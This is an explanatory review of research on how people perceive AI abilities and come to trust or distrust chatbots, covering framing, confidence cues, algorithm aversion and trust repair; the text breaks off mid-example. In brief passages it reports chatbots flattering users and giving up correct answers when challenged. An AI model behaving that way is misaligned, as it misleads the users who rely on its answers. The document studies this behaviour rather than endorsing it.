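The researcher survey gives some evidence against the idea that researchers stop counting an ability as part of intelligence once machines have it. Only 32% of respondents thought that current systems lacked problem solving, yet 74% still counted it as part of intelligence. Only 36% thought that the systems lacked language understanding, which 57% still counted. The most popular criteria also predate electronic computers, so they were not originally chosen to exclude them. Sternberg and Kaufman report in *Human Abilities* that experts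 at a 1921 symposium stressed the ability to learn and to adapt to the environment, and that experts stressed both again in 1986.

Dropping a criterion can also be a correction. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. The guess was reasonable but wrong. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and it could do little besides play chess. A critic might then have stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence because they had learned that chess doesn't require it, or only because a machine had won and they wanted to keep believing that machines aren't intelligent. It is hard to tell which afterwards, unless the critic said beforehand what a win would prove.

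### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests aim to measure generalization, the criterion of intelligence that researchers chose most often. François Chollet, who devised the first of these tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, regardless of how many it already has. In Højer and colleagues' survey, 37% of respondents accepted generalization tests as a measure of intelligence, more than accepted any other kind of test.

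In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first ARC-AGI test. Chollet wrote then that passing it did not amount to artificial general intelligence (a loose term for a system that can match people at most intellectual work), and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. His definition of intelligence dates from five years before o3, so he did not change it in response to the result. Under that definition, doing well on one kind of puzzle is evidence of intelligence but not proof, because a system that learns efficiently should manage the easy tasks too.

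The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It puts an AI system into small interactive games without explaining the rules or the goal. Like the first test, it measures how well a system copes with unfamiliar tasks, so a critic can move from that test to this one without changing their idea of intelligence. Learning unfamiliar games is good evidence of adaptability, but it doesn't show how well a system reasons about a legal dispute or plans a month's work.

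## What makes people overrate or underrate a system's abilities

Most people start from what they have heard about an AI system, judge its first answers partly by how they sound, and then guess from those answers what else it can do. Each of these steps can make the system seem more or less able than it is, and few people look up test results before they use it.

### What people hear beforehand

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos about language models, or no video. All three videos lasted under five minutes and gave the same account of how the models learn from data. One then presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described the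 tasks they suit, and the third presented them as social companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they thought language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

The companion video raised the average rating of cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, to 5.00, compared with 4.47 among everyone else, and of emotional capacities to 2.15, compared with 1.62. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video mentioned, so viewers had inferred more than the video stated. Although these viewers rated the models as more capable, they trusted the models' output less (4.31) than people who had watched the tool video (4.77).

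Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment nine months later, in August 2025, with 604 new participants, and the companion video had the same effect. Ratings of cognitive capacities had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22 on the items that both studies included, although the models had improved. Chen and colleagues suggest that ratings fell because people had become more familiar with the technology. The new participants also answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious model, and they followed its answers about equally often (74% to 77% of the time) whichever video they had seen.

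Critics of AI journalism often object to humanlike words, such as "think" and "decide". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words affect how people see AI. They had 815 people in the United States answer questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The questions included whether AI would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years and whether humans might lose control of it. Most participants read about either language models or recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on shopping and streaming sites. The humanlike version of the text stated that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version stated that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

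In Hou and colleagues' study, humanlike wording made little or no difference to the answers. But a separate group became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society after reading articles about its dangers, so a single session of reading could change opinions. These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' findings, because their companion video made a claim about what language models are, whereas Hou and colleagues changed only the words around the same claims and asked mostly about AI's consequences. Neither team could test the effects of years of exposure to such language.

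What people hear about a chatbot's motives can also affect how good they think it is. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) had people read a statement about a mental health chatbot's motives before talking to it. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people took part for about half an hour each. One group read that the chatbot cared about its users, another that it had no motives, and another that it was manipulative. In the first group, 88% believed what they had read, compared with 79% in the second and 44% in the third. People who had read that it was caring also rated its mental health advice more highly, although the chatbots were the same in every group.

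Half the participants talked to a chatbot that used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and half to ELIZA. With GPT-3, people who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became warmer too. The opposite happened with people who thought it was manipulative. Scientific American reports that this didn't happen with ELIZA. People's beliefs about a language model may therefore change how they write to it, which leads to replies that seem to confirm those beliefs. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the size of these effects may have changed.

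### How sure an answer sounds

Language models calculate the probability of each possible next piece of text. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, the probability it gives to that letter can serve as a measure of its confidence. This measure is often fairly accurate, in that models tend to be right more often when the probability is high. But users normally see only the text of the answer.

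*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information reaches the user. In its experiments, 301 native English speakers in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions from many subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now old.

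The researchers looked for two shortcomings in people's estimates. The first was poor calibration, a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Someone who gives each of ten answers an 80% chance of being right, when only six are, is overconfident by 20 percentage points. People's estimates were much worse calibrated than the models' own probabilities, and on the exam questions this was mainly because people overestimated how likely the answers were to be right.

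The second concerns discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is measured by how often a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' probabilities scored 75% to 78%, but people's estimates scored only 59% to 60%. Participants who thought they knew a subject well did no better than the rest.

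The choice of questions may explain some of people's overconfidence in the models. The researchers selected questions so that the models' confidence would range from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would expect a better score. The selection can't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, though, because that depends on which answers they doubted, not how many.

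In a further experiment, the models wrote explanations that expressed one of three levels of confidence in the answer: "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The explanations came in a long version (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short version (24 to 34 words) and a version with no reasons. As one would hope, people's confidence in the answer was lowest for "not sure" and highest for "sure".

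Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study also had more confidence in longer explanations, but these did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates favoured the correct answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people skim an explanation and treat its length as a sign of quality. This may partly explain why the lay readers in Shekar and colleagues' study found inaccurate medical answers so convincing.

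Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons, neither of which they tested, why models write more confidently than their probabilities justify. The first is that developers train models on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer detailed ones. The second is that once a model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

### Voice, warmth and flattery

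An answer can seem more accurate when it is read aloud as well as shown as text. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 use a simulated language model that either showed its answers as text or also read them aloud. The model called itself either "I" or "the system". People who heard the voice found the model more humanlike and rated its information as more accurate. Using "I" also made the information seem more accurate and less risky, but only in one of the study's contexts.

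*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,530 people from four generations. The voice again raised perceived accuracy, with no sign that the effect differed between generations. Using "I" had no general effect. The youngest participants, aged 18 to 26, consistently rated the system less competent and less accurate than older people did. The evidence for an effect of speech is therefore fairly good, but a chatbot that stopped calling itself "I" would probably seem about as able as before.

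Results on warmth are mixed. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, people tried medical chatbots that differed in how human they looked and how much empathy their replies expressed. Both features raised initial trust, and each strengthened the other's effect. Together they also made the chatbot seem more professional and dependable, which suggests people inferred competence from a friendly manner.

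A longer experiment found no such gain in trust. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people chatted with a friendly AI companion for five days and, in a separate condition, kept a journal. They rated the technology as much more empathetic after the chats (67.8 on average) than after the journal (51.6), but their trust in chatbots hardly differed (3.30 and 3.25). Warmth may affect first impressions more than settled opinions, or it may matter more in a medical chatbot than in a companion. Because the comparison was with a journal, the experiment also can't separate the effect of friendliness from that of using any chatbot.

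Unlike warmth, flattery can change what an answer says as well as its tone. A sycophantic chatbot tells users that they are right, and users have no obvious reason to doubt an answer they already agree with. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested whether a warning helps. Participants talked to a chatbot about a situation in which their own behaviour was in question. They then rated how objective and trustworthy it seemed, and said whether they had been in the right and whether they should apologise. As the title indicates, the labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. People may therefore be swayed by a chatbot's flattery even when they know that it flatters its users.

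### From a few answers to a general opinion

People can't test a system on every question they might ask it, so they have to generalise. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call how people do this the "human generalization function". It describes how likely someone thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered another.

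In one survey, people online estimated how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. They then saw the model's response to a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey gathered 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, should be little evidence of the model's ability at arithmetic.

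When people did revise their estimates, the changes were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on the survey, could often predict from the text of two questions whether the response to one would change people's expectations about the other. Its predictions suggest that people learn more from failures than from successes, especially on easy questions. Getting a basic question about colours wrong makes people more likely to doubt a model's ability in chemistry, while getting it right doesn't raise their opinion of that ability.

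This reasoning works well for people, who usually learn easy things before hard ones, but language models don't necessarily develop abilities in that order. Vafa and colleagues found cases in which Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly worked out the positions of football players after some of them had swapped, then failed on an almost identical problem. People who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second one right.

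People also seem slow to notice that a system's abilities are uneven. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Participants also tended to overestimate how well AI agents would do compared with themselves.

### Why a stronger model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues use these findings to argue that a better model can serve people worse. Suppose h(x | f) is the share of a user's questions to model f that consists of question x, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it does not. The accuracy that the user gets is

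Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

summed over all questions. An ordinary test keeps the shares fixed, so a model that answers everything a weaker one can, and more besides, cannot score lower. But real users choose what to ask, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do.

In their example, two models can do arithmetic, but the weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who has tried the weaker model gives it ten arithmetic problems, and it solves them all. After seeing the stronger model solve a hard problem, the user assumes it can do any mathematics and gives it ten problems of each of the three kinds. It gets 20 right and 10 wrong. If a wrong answer does the user more harm than a right answer does good, the user would have been better off with the weaker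 model.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by comparing eight models' answers with people's expectations, which they estimated using BERT. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well its performance matched those expectations. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for users who would ask any question they thought the model had at least an even chance of getting right. For cautious users, who wanted to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest (0.392).

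This is weaker evidence than it may seem. When mistakes count that heavily, the score roughly measures how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong. GPT-4 scored low because people would have doubted it slightly less on the questions it got wrong, probably because they would have seen it succeed more often. But failing less often doesn't raise GPT-4's score, so cautious users might still have suffered less harm from GPT-4 than from Alpaca. The gap was also small for scores calculated from a sample of 500 pairs of questions. And the people in the survey judged unnamed, hypothetical models, so nobody observed real users giving GPT-4 the wrong tasks.

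There seems to be no published replication with models from 2025 or 2026. The calculus example shows that a stronger model can do worse, and the results for GPT-4 suggest how this could have happened in 2024. How often it happens with current models is unknown.

### Easy for people, hard for machines

Researchers say AI has a "jagged frontier" because systems fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at others that people find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of models that could summarise vast amounts of text and write in dozens of languages but miscounted the letters in common words. Developers often fix well-known failures like this one, so examples date quickly.

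Newer models still differ from people in how they generalise. *CogGym* (2026) compares people with several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, on experiments from psychology. In one experiment, players see a few numbers and judge which others belong with them. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only 2 of 11 people thought 41 was likely to belong. Each of these three models answered yes in all ten attempts, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. That answer is reasonable, but someone who expected a model to think as people do would have predicted a different one. The researchers picked this example because the disagreement was extreme, so it doesn't show how common such disagreements are.

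Anthis and colleagues found no clear evidence that an AI's mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than its mistakes on hard ones. In their study, 577 American adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

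Participants had seen the diagrams in order of difficulty, so they could easily spot which kind the tool got wrong. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of failures if they can see it. People who use a chatbot for whatever comes up have a much harder time finding the pattern in its failures.

People also overestimate how much AI will help with easy tasks. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants predicted that help from an AI system would save time on 18 of 24 tasks, but help from another participant on only 5. The AI system actually saved people an average of 26 seconds on difficult tasks and no time on easy ones. It may have saved them effort on the easy tasks, and they could have mistaken this for saving time.

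### Which cues carry information about ability

A system's record on the same kind of task is good evidence of its ability, but people may make too little use of it. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, participants bid an average of 27 cents when the tool had succeeded nine times out of ten, 24 cents after seven successes and 21 cents after five. A bidder who was indifferent to risk and expected the same success rate to continue would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. From the best record to the worst, the average bid fell by only 6 cents, while that bidder's would have fallen by 20. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their skill at it.

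A model's expressions of doubt are informative only if they reflect its own probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgments in which the wording matched the probability, such as "not sure" when the probability was low. In these cases, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still did no better at answering the exam questions, because they didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted. Users who read "I am sure" usually can't check whether the wording reflects the model's probabilities.

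Contradictions in an explanation are also a useful warning, because two contradictory statements cannot both be true. Participants who worked with Theta noticed them, agreeing with its answer 85% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. Among those who had watched the machine video, agreement with answers that had contradictory explanations fell to 57%, the only sign that the videos affected reliance. But a consistent explanation does not prove that an answer is right. Chen and colleagues had chosen questions that few people could answer, and participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers at least as often as with its right ones.

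An answer's length, a spoken voice, a friendly manner and agreement with the user reveal very little about whether the answer is correct, and a developer can change any of them without making the model more accurate. How hard people find a task is a better guide to whether a system can do it, but an unreliable one, because a system that manages a hard task may fail at an easier one. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot can do a particular job would learn more by testing it on several examples of that job whose answers they already know.

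## How judged ability becomes trust, and how errors change it

People who think a chatbot is intelligent tend to take more of its advice. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found this among 410 American adults in the summer of 2024. People who thought the chatbot could feel were, if anything, less inclined to follow its advice.

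### Perceived intelligence and advice-taking

Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice really came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, which let the researchers control its format and accuracy. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' first answers (63%). When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Switching did not noticeably improve their accuracy, because when two equally accurate people disagree on a two-choice question, each is right half the time.

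Participants rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100, either before or after the quiz. Ten of the states concerned intelligence, such as planning, memory and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as fear, guilt and happiness. Researchers usually find these two dimensions when they study how people perceive minds. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

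Colombatto and colleagues used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how each rating relates to switching while taking the other into account. Ten more points of perceived intelligence went with about 3 percentage points more switching (a coefficient of 0.31). The coefficient for experience was −1.04, which looks more dramatic than it is. Unlike correlations, these coefficients can go beyond 1 or −1. The model also allowed each rating to change the other's influence, and most people rated experience near the bottom of the scale. Colombatto and colleagues describe the relationship with experience as weak.

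Participants also rated how conscious ChatGPT was, and 43% gave the lowest possible rating. Those who gave higher ratings reported more trust in ChatGPT's advice, both on the quiz (a correlation of 0.11) and in general (0.25), but they did not take more of it. Consciousness ratings had a correlation of −0.10 with switching, and a further analysis found strong evidence against a positive relationship. A researcher using only the questionnaire might therefore have concluded that people rely more on a chatbot they believe to be conscious. The questionnaire was still informative, since reported trust in the quiz advice had a correlation of 0.58 with switching.

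Colombatto and colleagues' correlations cannot establish their claim that attributing intelligence "enhanced trust". People who find ChatGPT useful at work may both think it clever and habitually follow its advice. Following advice might also make people think better of the adviser, although people who took the quiz before rating ChatGPT's intelligence gave it about the same rating (60) as people who rated it first (58).

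Chen and colleagues' experiments come closer to a causal test because the researchers assigned the videos at random. The companion video made models seem more intelligent and more capable of emotion, but it did not make people follow a model's answers more often. If perceived intelligence increases reliance and perceived emotion reduces it, the two effects could have cancelled out. An experiment would have to change perceived intelligence alone to settle this.

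The topic may matter too. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people might care more about whether an adviser seems to have feelings when they want advice about a relationship than when they want a fact, such as a population.

### What predicts trust across many studies

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, also find a close link between perceived ability and trust. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, combined 592 results from 104 articles. The table shows some of Yu's average correlations with trust, adjusted for the imprecision of the questionnaires.

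| Factor | Correlation with trust | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability | 0.70 | 8 |
| Perceived benevolence | 0.27 | 6 |
| Perceived integrity | 0.20 | 12 |
| Performance of the system | 0.24 | 68 |
| Humanlike qualities | 0.32 | 27 |
| Transparency about how it works | 0.26 | 66 |

Perceived ability probably influences trust less than the correlation between them suggests. Many trust questionnaires ask whether the system is reliable, which is close to asking about its ability, so part of the correlation may come from people answering nearly the same question twice.

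The much lower figure for performance is more surprising. This category mixes people's opinions of a system with features that researchers varied, such as its accuracy. The average was 0.36 in correlational studies but only 0.15 in experiments, probably because experimenters can make a system more accurate without participants noticing the full improvement. The correlation was also lower when researchers recorded what people did (0.14) than when they asked about attitudes (0.28), though a formal test did not confirm this difference.

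The figures for benevolence and integrity come from few studies, so the table is only limited evidence that people care much more about whether a system is competent than whether it is honest or well-meaning. Yu also included nothing published after April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, so few of the studies can have covered the kind of chatbot that people now confide in.

How much performance matters also depends on the kind of system. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 65 articles by Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2023), found that trust depends on many factors, some unrelated to how well a system works. Everett and colleagues report that, in this meta-analysis, performance predicted trust in plain algorithms and automated vehicles better than trust in robots and chatbots. People seem to judge a machine that talks to them partly as they would a person. The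 finding agrees with the preprint in which performance mattered most for Google Maps and morality for killer drones.

Culture also affects trust. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of trust in chatbots, found that perceived usefulness had a stronger effect on trust in Western cultures, while humanlike qualities had a stronger effect in Eastern ones. It also found that the effect of humanlike qualities was weaker in more individualistic cultures.

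Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) analysed 40 studies in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*. They found that people who expected a system to be useful and perform well trusted it more and had better attitudes towards it, and that this trust and these attitudes predicted an intention to use it. This fits the textbook account of trust, but the researchers chose the order of the steps themselves, and people who intend to use a system may not go on to use it.

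In the few results Yu found on trust and task performance, people who trusted an AI system more did worse at the task (a correlation of −0.38). These results came from only two articles, one on planning meals and one on a classification task. In both, people with more trust made more errors, apparently because they followed the system's mistakes. The correlation could be positive with a more accurate system.

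### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported experiments in which people predicted, for example, how well business students would do based on their applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make predictions and saw how each turned out. Others saw a human's results (usually their own), both sets of results, or neither. All participants then chose whether the model or the human would make the predictions that determined their bonus.

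Participants who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. Nobody can predict a student's results exactly, so anyone who watched the model saw it make mistakes. The human made bigger mistakes, but participants lost less confidence in the human because of them.

Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated quantities such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice in the form of a number, and could then revise their estimate. Some believed that the number came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers calculated how much weight each participant gave to the advice:

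(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight people give to advice can be measured by how far they move their estimate towards it, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. If a participant guesses 70 kg, is advised 80 kg and settles on 74 kg, the weight is 0.4. On average, participants gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters who worked in national security gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

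These findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants did not see the algorithm make mistakes, and in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who knew nothing about the model's record were more willing to choose it. Many people may start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see one fail.

Errors change people's trust only if people notice them. In Colombatto and colleagues' quiz, more than a third of the advice was wrong, but nobody told participants the correct answers. Participants switched their answers 57% of the time in the first 20 questions and 60% in the last 20, and those who received worse advice followed it about as often as the others. Users who ask a chatbot about something they cannot check are in much the same position.

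Whether people prefer AI also depends on the task. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, proposed that people consider how capable AI seems compared with humans, and whether the task calls for attention to a person's circumstances. Jackson Lu, one of the authors, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable and individual attention seems unnecessary. Otherwise, they prefer a human.

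The team tested this theory on more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, that compared preferences for AI and for humans. Coders rated how capable AI would seem in each setting and how much individual attention the task needed. The results fitted the theory. MIT Sloan reports that people tended to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. An MIT Sloan (2025) news release contrasts stock forecasts, for which people readily turn to AI, with skin cancer diagnosis, for which they may want a human doctor even if an AI system is more accurate. Patients may think that an algorithm will treat them as an average case. In one experiment that Everett and colleagues cite, Americans who worried more about algorithms overlooking what is distinctive about a person also trusted algorithms less.

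The theory can explain part of Dietvorst and colleagues' results, because seeing a model make mistakes presumably makes it seem less capable. It less easily explains why participants still chose the human after seeing the model do better. They may have thought that the human was more capable despite the evidence, or that each student deserved individual attention. The meta-analysis uses coders' ratings as a proxy for what participants thought, so it shows where each preference tends to occur but cannot establish why.

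It is also unclear whether giving AI a body helps. Yu reports that Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for intangible algorithms. But *Not all AI is created equal*, a meta-analysis of consumer research with 76,142 participants, found the most negative responses to robots and other embodied AI. The average aversion it found was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The two meta-analyses cover different studies, and people may welcome a robot less in a shop than in a laboratory.

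### How much trust one error costs

Suppose a user keeps track of a system's successes and failures, and their trust equals the share of successes. With 8 successes and 2 failures, trust is 8/10, or 0.80. One more failure lowers it to 8/11, or 0.73. It then takes four successes in a row to bring it back to 0.80 (12/15).

Now suppose that the user is so struck by the error that they count it three times. Trust falls to 8/13, or 0.62, and the system needs 12 successes in a row to get back to 20/25. In general, if the tally stands at S successes and F failures and the user counts an error w times, trust falls from S/(S + F) to S/(S + F + w), and

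w × S/F

successes restore it. The more a user trusts a system, the more successes it needs after an error. At 0.80 the number is four for an error counted once, but at 0.95 it is 19.

An error lowers trust less when the user has more experience with the system, but recovery takes just as many successes. A user who has seen 80 successes and 20 failures also starts at 0.80, and one more error lowers their trust only to 0.79. The system still needs four successes to bring it back to 0.80.

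Guo and Yang (2021), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, fitted a model of this kind to data from people who worked with simulated drones. Their model weights successes and failures separately for each person. They designed it to reproduce patterns from earlier experiments, in which failures usually affected trust more than successes did and trust became steadier with experience. Vafa and colleagues similarly found that people learn more from a language model's failures than from its successes.

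People can also underreact to failures. Anthis and colleagues' participants reacted less to a drawing tool's failures than someone who kept a tally would have. They watched the tool's attempts before they had any money at stake, so its failures may have been less memorable than those of a system they had already relied on.

Trust also changes more slowly than a system's performance. In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*, Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant that sometimes developed faults. After a fault began, people's trust fell over several trials, and it took time to recover.

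The same error can reduce trust in one kind of system more than in another. In *Almost Human* (2016), de Visser and colleagues gave people advice that gradually became less reliable. Participants' trust fell less when the adviser seemed more human. Yu cites an earlier review with a similar finding, that unreliability may reduce trust in plain algorithms more than in robots.

It can be reasonable to count an error more than once. If a chatbot gets a drug interaction wrong, it may well get similar ones wrong, since software tends to repeat its mistakes, while a pharmacist who makes the same error may only have been tired. That is a reason to doubt the chatbot's other advice on drug interactions, but a much weaker reason to doubt its spelling. Everett and colleagues write that trust falls quickly after errors, especially on tasks that people consider easy. Anthis and colleagues found no clear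 sign of this extra effect, so the effect may depend on how people encounter the errors.

Trust can depend on how much harm an error could do, as well as how likely it is. A patient may think a chatbot is right 95% of the time and still refuse to follow its advice, because one wrong answer could be fatal.

### Apologies, explanations and better performance

An apology can restore some trust, but several experiments suggest it has limits. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes. After each mistake, it apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. None of these fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after repeated mistakes. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials worked worst.

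The timing of an apology may matter as much as its wording. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had a robot guide people through a simulated building. After the robot had guided them badly, an apology or promise restored more trust if it came when they next had to decide whether to follow the robot than if it came straight after the mistake. De Visser and colleagues found that more human-seeming advisers largely lost their advantage when machines responded to errors in a humanlike way, for instance by apologising.

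Apologies may do less to restore moral trust than performance trust. In a 2004 study of trust between people, Kim and colleagues found that an apology restored trust better than a denial after a failure of competence, but a denial worked better after an accusation of dishonesty. An apology for dishonesty confirms that the person was dishonest. It is uncertain whether the same holds for chatbots, but if a company's medical chatbot had steered patients away from expensive treatment, an apology from the chatbot would be unlikely to reassure them.

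Explanations can be more useful, because they may tell people when the error is likely to happen again. Dzindolet and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), in which people searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automatic detector. After seeing the detector make errors, people distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. But the explanation also increased trust and reliance when they were unwarranted. People seem to have taken it as a reason to excuse errors in general, instead of using it to work out which of the detector's answers to doubt.

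An apology or explanation adds no successes to the tally. It gives people a reason to discount past failures only if something has changed, for instance because the developer has fixed the fault. A chatbot's apology is poor evidence of such a change. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that chatbots of the time often admitted to a mistake when a user challenged a correct answer.

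Better performance is the most informative way to repair trust after an error, but only if the system improves at the task it got wrong. A user who judges a chatbot's reliability across all tasks together would trust it again after twelve correct answers about spelling, but wouldn't know whether it still makes mistakes about drug interactions.

Most of this research took place in single sessions, with robots or with decision aids much simpler than a language model. People who use a chatbot every day see far more successes and failures than any of these participants did, and the developer may replace the underlying model. Their experience with the old model then only partly applies to the new one, and they may not know that the model has changed.

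## Why acting without a human can raise mistrust

A user may notice that a chatbot has recommended the wrong train before paying for the ticket, but will only find out afterwards if an AI agent buys it by itself. People therefore have a good reason to demand more of a system that acts than of one that only advises, even if the two are equally accurate.

Researchers have proposed further reasons why autonomy might put people off. A system that acts alone may seem to have intentions and therefore seem capable of betrayal. It may also seem threatening or unfit to make moral decisions, or make people feel that they have lost control. These explanations lead to different predictions, and experiments have tested many of them, though mostly with robots, imaginary assistants or games played for small sums of money.

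### The theory of perceived agency

Perceived agency is how far people see a system as acting on its own intentions. It differs from autonomy. A washing machine runs without anyone approving each step, but people don't think it has intentions. Vanneste and Puranam's *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency* sets out a theory of how perceived agency affects trust, starting from the observation that people tend to see modern AI as more agentic than other technology but less agentic than humans.

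INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* explains the theory behind this mistrust. Older systems follow fixed rules written by their designers, whereas modern ones learn from data and are harder to predict. People who can't tell how a system reached its conclusion are more likely to assume it has a will of its own. Giving a system a name, gender or voice can have the same effect.

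According to the theory, perceived agency raises trust because a system that seems to think, plan and act for itself appears more capable, as does its designer.

Perceived agency also changes whose trustworthiness matters. People who worry about a calculator worry about its manufacturer, but they may hold a system that seems to act for itself responsible for what it does. As INSEAD Knowledge puts it, "The more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings are." A weighted average is a simple way to picture this:

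overall trustworthiness = a × system's trustworthiness + (1 − a) × designer's trustworthiness,

where a rises with perceived agency. Suppose customers rate an insurance company 30 out of 100 and its pleasant chatbot 80. If a is 0.2, the overall figure is 40, and if a is 0.7, it is 65. For a respected hospital (90) with an erratic chatbot (50), the same change lowers the figure from 82 to 62. The insurer gains from a chatbot that seems independent, although the chatbot still serves the company's interests and its customers have just as much reason to be wary.

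The last part of the theory concerns betrayal aversion, which means disliking a loss more when a trusted party causes it than when chance does. Most people would rather lose £50 through a hole in their pocket than have a friend steal it. According to Vanneste and Puranam, the more agentic a system seems, the more people expect to mind if it lets them down.

Some invented numbers show why the net effect can go either way. Someone can keep £10 or hand it to an investment program, which returns £15 if things go well and £8 if they go badly. If they think a plain program has a 60% chance of doing well, handing over the money is worth £12.20 on average. Suppose a program that seems more agentic also seems more able, with a 70% chance. The average rises to £12.90, but a bad result now feels like a betrayal, which hurts as much as losing a further £B. The value is then

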